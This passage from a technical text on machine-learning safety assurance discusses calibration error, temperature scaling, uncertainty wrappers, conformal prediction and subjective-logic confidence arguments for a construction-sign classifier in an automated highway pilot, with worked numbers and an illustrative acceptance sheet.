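The ECE depends on where developers draw the bins. In the example, the 700 images above 0.99 have an average confidence of 0.998 and an accuracy of 0.98, so the classifier is overconfident there by 1.8 points. The other 200 images in the top bin have an average confidence of 0.917 and an accuracy of 0.935, so it is underconfident by the same amount. The two gaps partly cancel in a single bin, so splitting the bin at 0.99 raises the ECE from 0.0186 to 0.0258 without any change to the classifier. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE. Developers therefore have to fix the bins in the target before the test, because otherwise they could choose wide bins to get a low figure.

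More bins mean fewer images in each, which biases the ECE upward. The formula uses absolute gaps, so random deviations in either direction add to the total. A perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences all lie close to 0.9 has a true calibration error of zero, but its expected ECE on 480 images in ten bins of 48 is about 0.035. With 12,000 images in ten bins, it is about 0.007. The bias is worse when several images show the same physical sign, as in the German benchmark.

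Newer estimators reduce these problems in several ways. Bins with equal numbers of images avoid nearly empty ones, and *From Snow to Rain* uses them for its sign classifiers. Kernel estimators drop the bins altogether and compare each confidence with the accuracy of images at similar confidences, although someone still has to choose how similar. Another correction works with squared gaps and subtracts the part that chance would produce:

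corrected squared gap = (accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

If a bin has 50 images, an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.86, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0025. Subtracting the correction gives a negative number, so the bin gives no evidence of a calibration error. With 5,000 images and the same confidence and accuracy, the correction is close to zero and the four-point gap is real.

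Developers can also simulate a perfectly calibrated classifier. They keep the reported confidences, randomly mark each label as correct with probability equal to its confidence, and calculate the ECE. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of ECE values that chance alone would produce. Developers can then check whether a measured ECE of 0.03 on 480 images is larger than chance would explain.

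Sixteen construction signs are too few for any estimator to measure calibration reliably. Pooling data from different conditions increases the sample size but hides differences between those conditions. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, combined all severities of a disturbance because its calibration plots for single severities were too noisy. Doing the same for sign recognition would mix light fog with dense fog. Collecting more construction signs is probably a better use of effort.

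Wrong labels in the test data distort the result as well. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) works out the effect when a share ε of the labels is wrong at random and there are k classes:

measured accuracy ≈ (1 − ε) × true accuracy + ε / (k − 1) × (1 − true accuracy)

Label errors change a classifier's measured accuracy but not its confidences. With 43 sign types and 1% wrong labels, a classifier that is right 99.8% of the time above the confidence threshold appears to be right only 98.8% of the time, so it fails a 1% limit on errors. This calculation assumes that label errors make a good classifier look worse. Kläs and colleagues assume the opposite for safety, that each wrong label hides a mistake by the classifier. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether people mislabel the same difficult signs as the network does, so someone should re-examine the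 few confident errors one by one.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, which Guo and colleagues link partly to network size. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, corrects all confidences after training with a single number T.

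Developers first set aside labelled images that the network did not see in training. They divide all the raw scores by T, apply the softmax function, and calculate the average of −log(confidence in the true sign). This loss is especially large when the network is confident and wrong. They then find the T that minimises the loss and keep that value. Suppose there are only two signs, and the higher raw score always leads by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.982, but the network is right only 90% of the time. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of 2.2, so the best T is 4 / 2.2, or about 1.8.

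With T = 2, the earlier image's scores of 4 for "construction", 2 for "general danger" and 1 for "traffic lights" become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidences change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Dividing the scores by a positive number cannot change their order, so every image keeps its top label. Accuracy and ordinary recall therefore stay the same, and Herd and Burton's network would still recognise 470 of 480 construction images. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the scores preserves the top label for every image.

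Scaling does change recall above a threshold. A pilot that hands over at 0.8 would respond to this image before scaling but not afterwards. Lowering the threshold doesn't restore the old decisions, because scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.90 falls to 0.75 if one other sign has the remaining 0.10, while a confidence of 0.92 falls to 0.34 if the remaining 0.08 is spread evenly over 42 signs. Developers have to fit the temperature first, then choose the threshold and measure recall with both in place.

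The method can also make very accurate classifiers overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration images, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1. This can easily happen with traffic signs, since a network with 99.9% accuracy has a 61% chance of making no mistakes on 500 independent images. The simplest safeguard they mention is to forbid values of T below 1, so that scaling can never increase confidence.

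### Confidence in snow, rain and noise

One temperature suits one mix of conditions. *From Snow to Rain* measured calibration on CURE-TSR, a set of real and computer-generated images of 14 sign types, with 3,334 test images for each of five levels of snow and rain. At the second level of snow, networks had accuracies of about 97% and an ECE of 4% to 5%. In the heaviest rain, three of the training methods gave these results:

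| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 57.9% | over 30% |
| AugMix (random handcrafted distortions) | 29.7% | 54.6% |
| Worst-case weather from a generative model | 62.8% | 20.6% |

If the AugMix network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 84% while it got fewer than a third of the signs right. Even the best-calibrated methods had an ECE of about 20% in the heaviest rain, so none of them could support a threshold of 0.99 there. The networks were small and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and a larger model might do better. The study did not test the occluded signs in CURE-TSR.

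Research on other images supports the same conclusion. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that, on small photographs of everyday objects, calibration error rose steadily for every method as the disturbance became more severe. Ordinary temperature scaling deteriorated most under strong noise. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which tests detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, temperature scaling left about twice as much calibration error as two more flexible corrections in both snow and fog.

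A robustness test that measures only accuracy can miss this problem. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image models, found a correlation of only 0.63 between how much a disturbance hurt a model's ability to separate classes and how much it hurt the model's calibration. Some models ranked cases well even as their ECE rose by about 0.1. The benchmark also found that recalibration cut ECE by 54% to 77% on its main tests but could not restore a lost ability to separate classes. Tests of the highway pilot therefore need to check both recall and the limit on confident errors at each level of fog and rain.

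### Uncertainty wrappers

A car often has information about driving conditions that the classifier does not use, such as readings from a rain sensor. Michael Kläs, Lisa Jöckel and others at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, use this information in a wrapper around the classifier to estimate its risk of error. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) introduced the approach with traffic signs as an example. The wrapper treats the classifier as a black box and can ignore its softmax confidence.

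*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how to build an uncertainty wrapper. Developers list factors that could affect the classifier, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or the size of the sign in the image. They record these factors for many images, along with whether the classifier was right, and train a decision tree that splits the images into groups with similar error rates. One group might be "heavy rain, sign smaller than 20 pixels". They then use fresh images to calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each group. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's bound. A separate part of the wrapper uses data such as GPS position to estimate the chance that the car is outside the intended scope.

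The upper bound on a group's error rate depends on how many images the group contains. With 200 independent images and no errors, the bound is 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. Reporting an uncertainty below 1% at the same confidence takes at least 688 independent images with no errors.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the wrapper to successive frames and tested it on GTSRB. They used the 1,307 tracks in the training part and assigned 392 tracks each to calibration and testing. To imitate real driving, they added nine kinds of disturbance, including rain, haze, backlight, motion blur and dirt on the sign or lens. They used historical German weather records and street locations to combine these disturbances realistically. They made 28 versions of each track and took ten successive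 frames from each.

On single frames, the classifier was wrong 7.89% of the time. A majority vote over all frames so far cut this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. The harder question is how uncertain the result of the vote is. Groß and colleagues compared several rules for combining the frames' uncertainties:

| Uncertainty after the vote | Brier score | Unreliability | Part due to overconfidence |
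|---|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 0.0498 | 0.00112 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all frames | 0.0490 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest of all frames | 0.0481 | 0.00152 | 0.0002 |
| Highest of all frames | 0.0588 | 0.01002 | under 0.000001 |
| New wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.00101 | 0 |

The product of the frames' uncertainties is correct only if the frames fail independently. Ten frames with 5% uncertainty each give a product of about one in ten trillion, which is absurd if the same dirt covers the sign in all ten. The product's estimated error rates typically differed from the real ones by 7.5 percentage points (the square root of unreliability), compared with 3.3 for the latest frame alone. Yet the product had the better Brier score because it separated good results from bad ones more sharply, so choosing by Brier score would have meant picking the more dangerous method.

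The new wrapper adds features of the sequence to its decision tree, such as the share of earlier frames that agree with the current vote and the sum of their certainties. These two alone were enough for the best score. Most of the improvement came from resolution, which rose from 0.004 to 0.018. (Groß and colleagues say the wrapper was best on every measure, but the original wrapper on single frames, without a vote, had a slightly lower unreliability of 0.00094.)

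In 65.9% of cases, the new wrapper reported an uncertainty of 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence. A car that requires 99% certainty could act on about two-thirds of the results, even though the classifier alone was right on only 92% of images. But the calibration images are many versions of just 392 physical signs. If each sign counts once, even a perfect result on all 392 would support an uncertainty no lower than 1.7% at the same confidence. That figure is too pessimistic because the versions differ in weather, but 0.72% is probably too optimistic.

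The figures also cover all sign types together, so the wrapper could underestimate the risk for construction signs. One remedy is to include the classifier's answer among the factors. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) did this for a model that sorts blood cells, and the estimates improved.

Decision trees have sharp boundaries, so the estimate can jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrians. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising, but they are harder for an expert to check. A wrapper can also miss conditions that are not on its list.

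The scope estimate is meant to catch some of these surprises. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) compares batches of 50 new images with the training data. Ten batches of German signs gave values from 0 to 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers gave values from 0.88 to 1.00. However, house numbers are an easy case. Collecting 50 frames also takes two seconds at 25 frames per second, which may be longer than the pilot has. Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but doubt that they belong in a quantitative argument, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

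### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence. The set contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) gives the usual recipe:

1. Take n labelled images that the network did not see in training, and calculate a score of 1 − confidence in the true sign for each.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
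3. For a new image, include every sign whose score is at most q.

With 999 images and α = 1%, q is the 990th score. If q is 0.93, the set includes every sign with a confidence of at least 0.07. The image with confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 would give the set "construction, general danger". The pilot could hand over whenever the set includes "construction".

The guarantee holds even if the classifier's confidences are poorly calibrated, since a poor classifier produces larger sets. However, the new images must come from the same conditions as the calibration images. The blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* notes that the probability of including the true label is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not needlessly cautious on average.

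Calibrating on construction signs alone would be better for the pilot. The recipe then guarantees that the prediction set contains "construction" for at least 99% of construction signs, which is a guarantee on recall. This takes at least 99 independent construction signs. With the 16 in the German test set, the lowest possible α is 1/17, or 5.9%, and for anything stricter the prediction set has to include every sign on the list.

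The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the true coverage from any one set can fall below the target. With 999 images and α = 1%, about 46% of calibration sets lead to a true coverage below 99%. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) makes the same point about its results, where two versions aimed for 90% and reached 92.1% and 89.4%. A wrapper's bound, by contrast, has a stated confidence level. Like average recall, the conformal guarantee can also hide a failure in one condition, such as a low sun.

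*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested thresholds set on clean photographs against altered ones. With a moderate change in brightness, the prediction sets contained the true label 84% of the time. With the strongest change in contrast, this fell to 5%, and about 76% of the sets were empty. The car could at least treat an empty set as an unknown sign, but the other 19% of sets contained only wrong labels.

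Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023), in *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and concluded that it did not deliver the guarantees safety-critical uses require. They relate the size of the prediction sets to how often the true label is among the network's top few choices. Traffic-sign classifiers have fewer classes and higher accuracy, so their sets would probably be smaller, but a sign whose true label the network ranks near the bottom causes the same difficulty.

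Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* that the wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single labels, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of labels, a combination of the two adapted best to the difficulty of each input and came closest to the target coverage under different conditions.

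## Combining the results into an acceptance decision

An acceptance sheet lists the targets for recall, false alarms, robustness, bias and calibration together, so that engineers can decide whether to accept a classifier. The sheet below is for the highway pilot's construction-sign classifier, and its values are all illustrative. The pilot is meant to work by day and night, down to a visibility of 200 metres. Each construction sign is counted once, and it counts as a hit if the full decision rule registered it in time.

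| Property | Metric and threshold | Conditions | Sample and result | Bound at 95% confidence | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Recall at least 99% | Whole operating domain, in natural proportions | 1,700 new signs, 6 missed | 99.3%, pass | Retrain |
| False alarms | At most 1 needless handover per 1,000 km | Same drives | 20,000 km, 12 handovers | 0.97 per 1,000 km, pass | Raise the confidence threshold and retest recall |
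| Robustness | Recall at least 99% | Visibility 350 to 1,000 m | 500 signs, 1 missed | 99.1%, pass | Retrain with fog images |
| Robustness | Recall at least 99% | Visibility 200 to 350 m | 500 signs, 11 missed | 96.4%, **fail** | Retrain with fog images, or hand over in such fog |
| Absence of bias | Recall at least 99% | Night | 150 signs, none missed | 98.0%, **fail** | Collect more signs, no use at night until then |
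| Reliable confidence | At most 1% wrong labels above a confidence of 0.99 | All sign types | 5,000 signs, 31 wrong | 0.84%, pass | Recalibrate and choose a new threshold |

A classifier has to pass every row to be accepted, and this one fails two, for different reasons. In the thicker fog, a classifier with a true recall of 99% would miss 11 or more of 500 signs only about 1% of the time, so this one is almost certainly too weak there. At night it made no mistakes, but 150 signs are too few to show a recall of 99%.

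The sheet treats each result as accurate. A reviewer may still doubt the 99.3%, for instance because the test drives left out some kinds of road. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for cognitive systems, have tried to quantify such doubts and combine them with the test results.

### Opinions and discounts

They use subjective logic, where an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, the opinion is

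belief b = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief d = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. The expected probability is

E = b + a × u

where a is the base rate, the probability that one would assume without any evidence. It is usually 0.5. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, the same kind of curve that describes recall after a test, so engineers can read a confidence interval from it. They can also turn an opinion back into counts, because r = 2b / u and s = 2d / u.

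Trust discounting weakens one opinion by another. If opinion A concerns recall and opinion B concerns how far to trust A, the result is

belief = b_B × b_A

disbelief = b_B × d_A

uncertainty = d_B + u_B + b_B × u_A

Distrust of A therefore adds to uncertainty, not to disbelief. This makes sense for a witness, because learning that a witness is unreliable is not evidence that the testimony is false.

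### How 98% becomes 94%

Herd and Burton apply these formulas to the network that recognised 470 of 480 construction images and get an opinion about recall of (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). Their cautious estimate of recall at this point is 95.6%, the lower end of their interval.

They then discount this opinion by one about calibration, which they base on the Brier score for the 480 construction images. They treat the sum of the squared differences between confidence and outcome, 2.148, as the evidence against good calibration. They report the calibration opinion as (0.995, 0.004, 0.0002) and the discounted opinion as (0.971, 0.021, 0.01), with an interval from 0.94 to 0.994. The cautious estimate of recall therefore falls to 94%.

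The uncertainty of 0.0002 does not follow from 480 images, since 2/482 is 0.004. It would fit the whole test set of about 12,630 images, so the calculation probably used the wrong total. With 480 images, the calibration opinion is (0.991, 0.004, 0.004) and the discounted opinion is (0.967, 0.021, 0.013). The discounted opinion's 95% interval runs from 0.943 to 0.992, so the figure of 94% still holds. It holds because two errors nearly cancel, as the printed uncertainty is too small but the printed interval is again a 99% interval and therefore too wide. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article about the same example, gives 96% and then about 95%, the values that 95% intervals would produce from the printed opinions.

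Herd and Burton also discount for data coverage, the share of required combinations of conditions that appear in the dataset. They had no measurement of it, so they tried a range of values. They report that the lower bound falls to 0.91 at 99% coverage and 0.70 at 90%. Recalculated with the corrected opinion and true 95% intervals, and treating the coverage figure itself as certain, the steps are:

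| Opinion about recall | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Equivalent number of images | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 480 | 0.962 |
| After calibration | 0.967 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 155 | 0.943 |
| After calibration and 99% coverage | 0.957 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 87 | 0.92 |
| After calibration and 90% coverage | 0.870 | 0.019 | 0.111 | 16 | 0.77 |

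The fifth column shows how much evidence the discount removes. A calibration result that Herd and Burton describe as fairly good removes two-thirds of it. Even a perfect result, with squared errors of zero, would halve the evidence and lower the bound from 0.962 to 0.952, because the calibration opinion has its own uncertainty. Under this rule, running an additional test always weakens the developers' case, however well the classifier does.

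### What the discount leaves out

The Brier score in this example uses only images that show construction signs. A network that classified every image as "construction" with full confidence would therefore have 100% recall and a perfect Brier score. The same calculation would give it a lower bound of 0.985, above the real network's 0.943, although fewer than 4% of its reports would be correct. This network would fail the acceptance sheet's limit on needless handovers.

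The link from calibration to recall is also doubtful. Herd and Burton argue that bad calibration may cause misclassifications and so distort the counts of hits and misses. But those counts depend only on which label the classifier ranks first, and temperature scaling changes calibration without changing that label. Calibration matters to the pilot when it compares a confidence with a threshold, and measuring recall at that threshold is then a direct test.

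The sum of 2.148 is hard to explain. When the network gives an image another label, its confidence in "construction" can't exceed 0.5, so the squared error for that image is at least 0.25. Ten misses therefore contribute at least 2.5, which is more than the sum. Perhaps the calculation used the confidence in the top label instead, which would allow a lower total. Either way, the ten misses count twice, as evidence against the recall and against the calibration.

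*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, defines two opinions as independent only if the evidence behind them does not overlap. The recall and calibration opinions rest on the same 480 images, so they are not independent. Herd and colleagues recommend averaging dependent opinions about the same claim instead of adding up their evidence, but that does not help here because recall and calibration are different claims.

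The example also counts images instead of physical signs. Even a perfect result on the 16 signs would give an opinion of only (0.889, 0, 0.111) before any discount. Counting signs is therefore a far larger correction than the one for calibration.

Herd and Burton call their work preliminary and incomplete. They cover only a few metrics, all of them ratios, whereas much safety evidence is qualitative. They model only relationships that increase uncertainty, although other evidence, such as a good robustness result, might reduce it. They also say experiments are still needed to check how well the resulting distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the 94% is best read as a caution against relying on the measured 98%, not as a bound on recall.

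### When the assumptions may not hold

A different calculation starts from the safety contract, which promises a result only while certain assumptions hold. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, ask how confident one can be in the result when the assumptions themselves are uncertain. They use the subjective-logic version of a familiar rule, the law of total probability:

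P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe, if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(safe, if they fail)

Their example is again a construction-sign classifier for a highway pilot. The assumptions are that the camera works and that the weather stays within the specified range. Three opinions go into the calculation:

| Claim | Basis | Opinion | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | Judgement: "very likely true with high confidence" | (0.874, 0.051, 0.075) | 0.911 |
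| The classifier is right if they hold | 500 hits and 10 misses | (0.977, 0.020, 0.004) | 0.979 |
| The system stays safe if they fail | No information | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

The result is an opinion of (0.89, 0.018, 0.092), with an expected probability of 0.98 and a lower bound of 0.896. The expected probability looks wrong. Putting the numbers from the last column into the ordinary rule gives

0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.94

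The belief, disbelief and uncertainty are correct, so the difference must come from the base rate. An expected value of 0.98 requires 0.89 + a × 0.092 = 0.98, so the base rate a is about 0.98, not 0.5. The deduction operator apparently sets the base rate to this value so that it is consistent with the other opinions. If nothing is known about the system's behaviour when the assumptions fail, the only consistent base rate is the success rate when they hold, which is 500/510, or 0.98.

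In effect, the calculation assumes that a pilot with a broken camera is as safe as one with a working camera, but the table gives the chance of safe behaviour with a broken camera as 0.5. If the base rate for the result is also set to 0.5, the expected probability is 0.94 and the lower bound drops from 0.896 to about 0.80. Even 0.5 is optimistic for a safety argument, because a classifier that receives no usable image will miss the sign. If the system always failed whenever the assumptions failed, the expected probability would be 0.89.

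The judgement about the assumptions affects the lower bound more than the test does. An uncertainty of 0.075 corresponds to about 25 observations, and a different expert might have chosen "likely" instead of "very likely". Herd and colleagues acknowledge that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes.

Their structure is still useful for finding the weakest part of the argument. Raising the classifier's recall from 97.9% to 99.9% would lift the expected probability from 0.94 to 0.955. A check that detected a failed camera or bad weather, and handed over safely nine times out of ten, would lift it to 0.97. Developers who looked only at recall would probably work on improving the classifier, which offers the smaller gain.

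### One equation for tests and operation

Kläs and colleagues also combine several kinds of evidence, but they keep every quantity a probability of something that happens on the road. The earlier stop-sign calculations for test failures, wrong labels and images from outside the intended scope are parts of a single inequality:

P(miss without warning) ≤ (m + l) × (1 − o − c) + o × (1 − g)

- m is the upper bound on the miss rate from the test.
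- l is the share of wrong labels in the test data.
- o is the probability that the car is outside the intended scope.
- c is the lower bound on the share of misses that a check flags while driving.
- g is the share of out-of-scope cases that another check, such as GPS, detects.

The target is 0.002. With o = 0.0005, c = 0.30 and g = 0.495, m + l may be at most 0.0025. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, m may be at most 0.0015. At the required confidence of 99.99%, the classifier could then miss up to roughly 105 of the 100,000 test images. With the same label errors but no runtime checks or out-of-scope images, the limit would be 63.

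Additional evidence can therefore help as well as harm, whereas trust discounting only ever weakens the result.

Kläs and colleagues count undetected out-of-scope images as misses, and the same worst-case reasoning works for data coverage in the construction-sign example. Suppose that coverage means the share of real driving that resembles the test data, and that the classifier misses every sign in the rest:

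| Coverage | Lower bound with trust discounting | Lower bound if the classifier misses every uncovered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Even if the classifier failed in every uncovered condition, recall would be higher than the trust-discounted figure, so the discount is too pessimistic on this reading. But Herd and Burton measure coverage by counting combinations of conditions, and the missing 10% of combinations could make up 1% of real driving or 30%. At 30%, total failure in those conditions would reduce recall to 0.67, below the discounted bound of 0.77, so the bound would be too optimistic. Neither calculation is reliable until developers know how often the missing conditions occur.

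Some inputs to the inequality are also weak. The probability of being outside the scope comes partly from expert estimates. Kläs and colleagues want these to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level, which is hard to verify at 99.99%. They work through only one data problem, wrong labels, and leave biased or incomplete datasets to future work.

They also don't treat meeting the numerical target as sufficient. A second branch of their safety argument requires developers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a classifier just meets its target and a week of extra training data would halve the misses, developers should collect the data.

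### Updating the estimates from field data

Testing before release can't settle every item in the acceptance sheet, because some conditions are too rare to sample. Cars on the road pass many more signs than the tests include, so developers can run the classifier in shadow mode on those cars and count its mistakes. The mistakes do no harm because the classifier doesn't influence driving in this mode.

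Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a framework for using such data without averaging over conditions. They divide the operating domain into situations, such as "fog at dawn", and keep a separate opinion about the component for each one. The situation may be uncertain, so each observation counts fractionally towards each possible one. If the car assigns a probability of 80% to clear air and 20% to fog, and the classifier misses a sign, the count of misses rises by 0.8 for clear air and 0.2 for fog. A weighted combination of the opinions then describes the whole domain.

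They tested the framework in a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 cycles, in which the estimates approached the true failure rates that they had set. They then applied it to a network that detects people in BDD100K, a large set of American driving images with notes on weather and time of day:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
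| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall is 65%, but recall in fog at dawn or dusk is only about 25%. Combining the situations by weight gives the same expected recall for the whole domain, but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. This is equivalent to having about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. The extra uncertainty arises because some situations have few samples and because we don't know exactly how often each situation occurs.

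Herd and colleagues recommend improving the model where recall and uncertainty are both low, and collecting more data where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high. The fog and night rows of the acceptance sheet differ in the same way. However, they put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, even though its recall of 25% is inadequate. If the 22 observations are independent, the true recall is at most about 42% at 95% confidence, though several of the 22 people may appear in the same image, which would weaken this conclusion. More data would sharpen the estimate, but there is already good reason to improve the model or keep it out of such fog.

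Fractional counting can bias the accuracy estimates, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of signs in clear air and 70% in fog. In half of all cases the weather sensor reports an 80% chance of clear air, in the other half an 80% chance of fog, and these chances are accurate. With enough data, the estimates settle at 90% for clear air and 79% for fog, which overstates the classifier's accuracy in fog by nine percentage points.

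Wrong weather labels can do more damage. Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day observations into other situations and found that the estimates there became too optimistic. They conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and don't produce overconfident results. Their formulas suggest otherwise for rare situations. Fog at dawn or dusk, the most dangerous situation in the table, would look ordinary and well tested if a tenth of the clear-day observations were wrongly assigned to it. Its expected recall would rise from 0.25 to 0.63, and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.004.

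The framework has other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues list. The number of situations multiplies with every condition added, all misses count equally, and old observations never lose weight even if performance drifts. It also can't cover situations that nobody thought to define. The experiments used simulated data and an existing set of labelled images, so they avoided the main practical difficulty of field data, which is that a car can't detect its own misses. Someone has to label the recordings or find the misses using another source, such as a map or the driver's behaviour.

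*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives violations more weight than successes so that warnings come sooner. Its example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 of 2,440 cones before deployment. During driving, a monitor checks windows of ten frames and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. A window without violations raises confidence a little, while any violation shifts some belief directly to disbelief. By the paper's description of the rule, one violation in a window should shift about a twelfth of the belief, whereas counting it as one more failure among thousands of observations would barely change confidence.

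Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that this departs from Bayesian updating. The resulting number is therefore an alarm level, not an estimate of recall, so it shouldn't go into the acceptance sheet. They tested the monitor in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known.

### After a failed target

The classifier in the acceptance sheet fell short in fog with a visibility of 200 to 350 metres, and has been tested on too few signs at night. The night result needs only more testing, and the classifier will reach the required 299 signs if it recognises the next 149 without a miss. There are four options for dealing with the fog result.

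Developers can retrain the network with added images of construction signs in fog. The new network may do worse in other conditions, so they have to test it on every row of the sheet, using new signs for any row where they studied the earlier failures. Field data from the old version also no longer count in full. Retraining is the natural choice when the weakness has a clear cause in the data, but it is slow and can't help with signs that fog has made unreadable.

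The pilot could **narrow its operating domain** by handing over whenever visibility drops below 350 metres and staying off at night until the extra tests are complete. Without the night signs, the first row has 1,550 signs with six misses, which still supports a recall of 99.2%. But the car then depends on detecting fog. If 2% of construction signs stand in fog thicker than the limit and the visibility check detects 90% of these cases, 0.2% of the signs remain in undetected fog. If the classifier misses all of them, the bound on all misses rises from 0.76% to 0.96%, just within the target. If the check detects only 80%, the bound is 1.16% and the pilot fails.

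A second channel, such as a map of current roadworks, could reveal signs that the camera misses. To pass the fog row, the combined system may miss at most one of 500 signs, so the map would have to reveal at least ten of the 11 that the classifier missed. The best test is to count the combined system's misses on new drives, because multiplying the two separate failure rates assumes that the failures are independent.

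The classifier's developers should report the weakness to the vehicle's designers, who can change things the developers can't, such as the car's speed in fog. At a lower speed, the full decision rule may miss fewer signs with the same network. The designers may also find that another part of the car already covers the hazard, and move some of the risk budget to the classifier. A new threshold is legitimate if it follows from such a change in the vehicle. Lowering the threshold to 96% only because the classifier scored 97.8% in fog would turn a failure into a pass without any such change.

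In this illustration, narrowing the domain is the quickest safe choice. The engineers could accept the classifier for daytime driving with visibility of at least 350 metres, provided tests confirm the visibility check's 90% detection rate. They could retrain the classifier for fog in the meantime.
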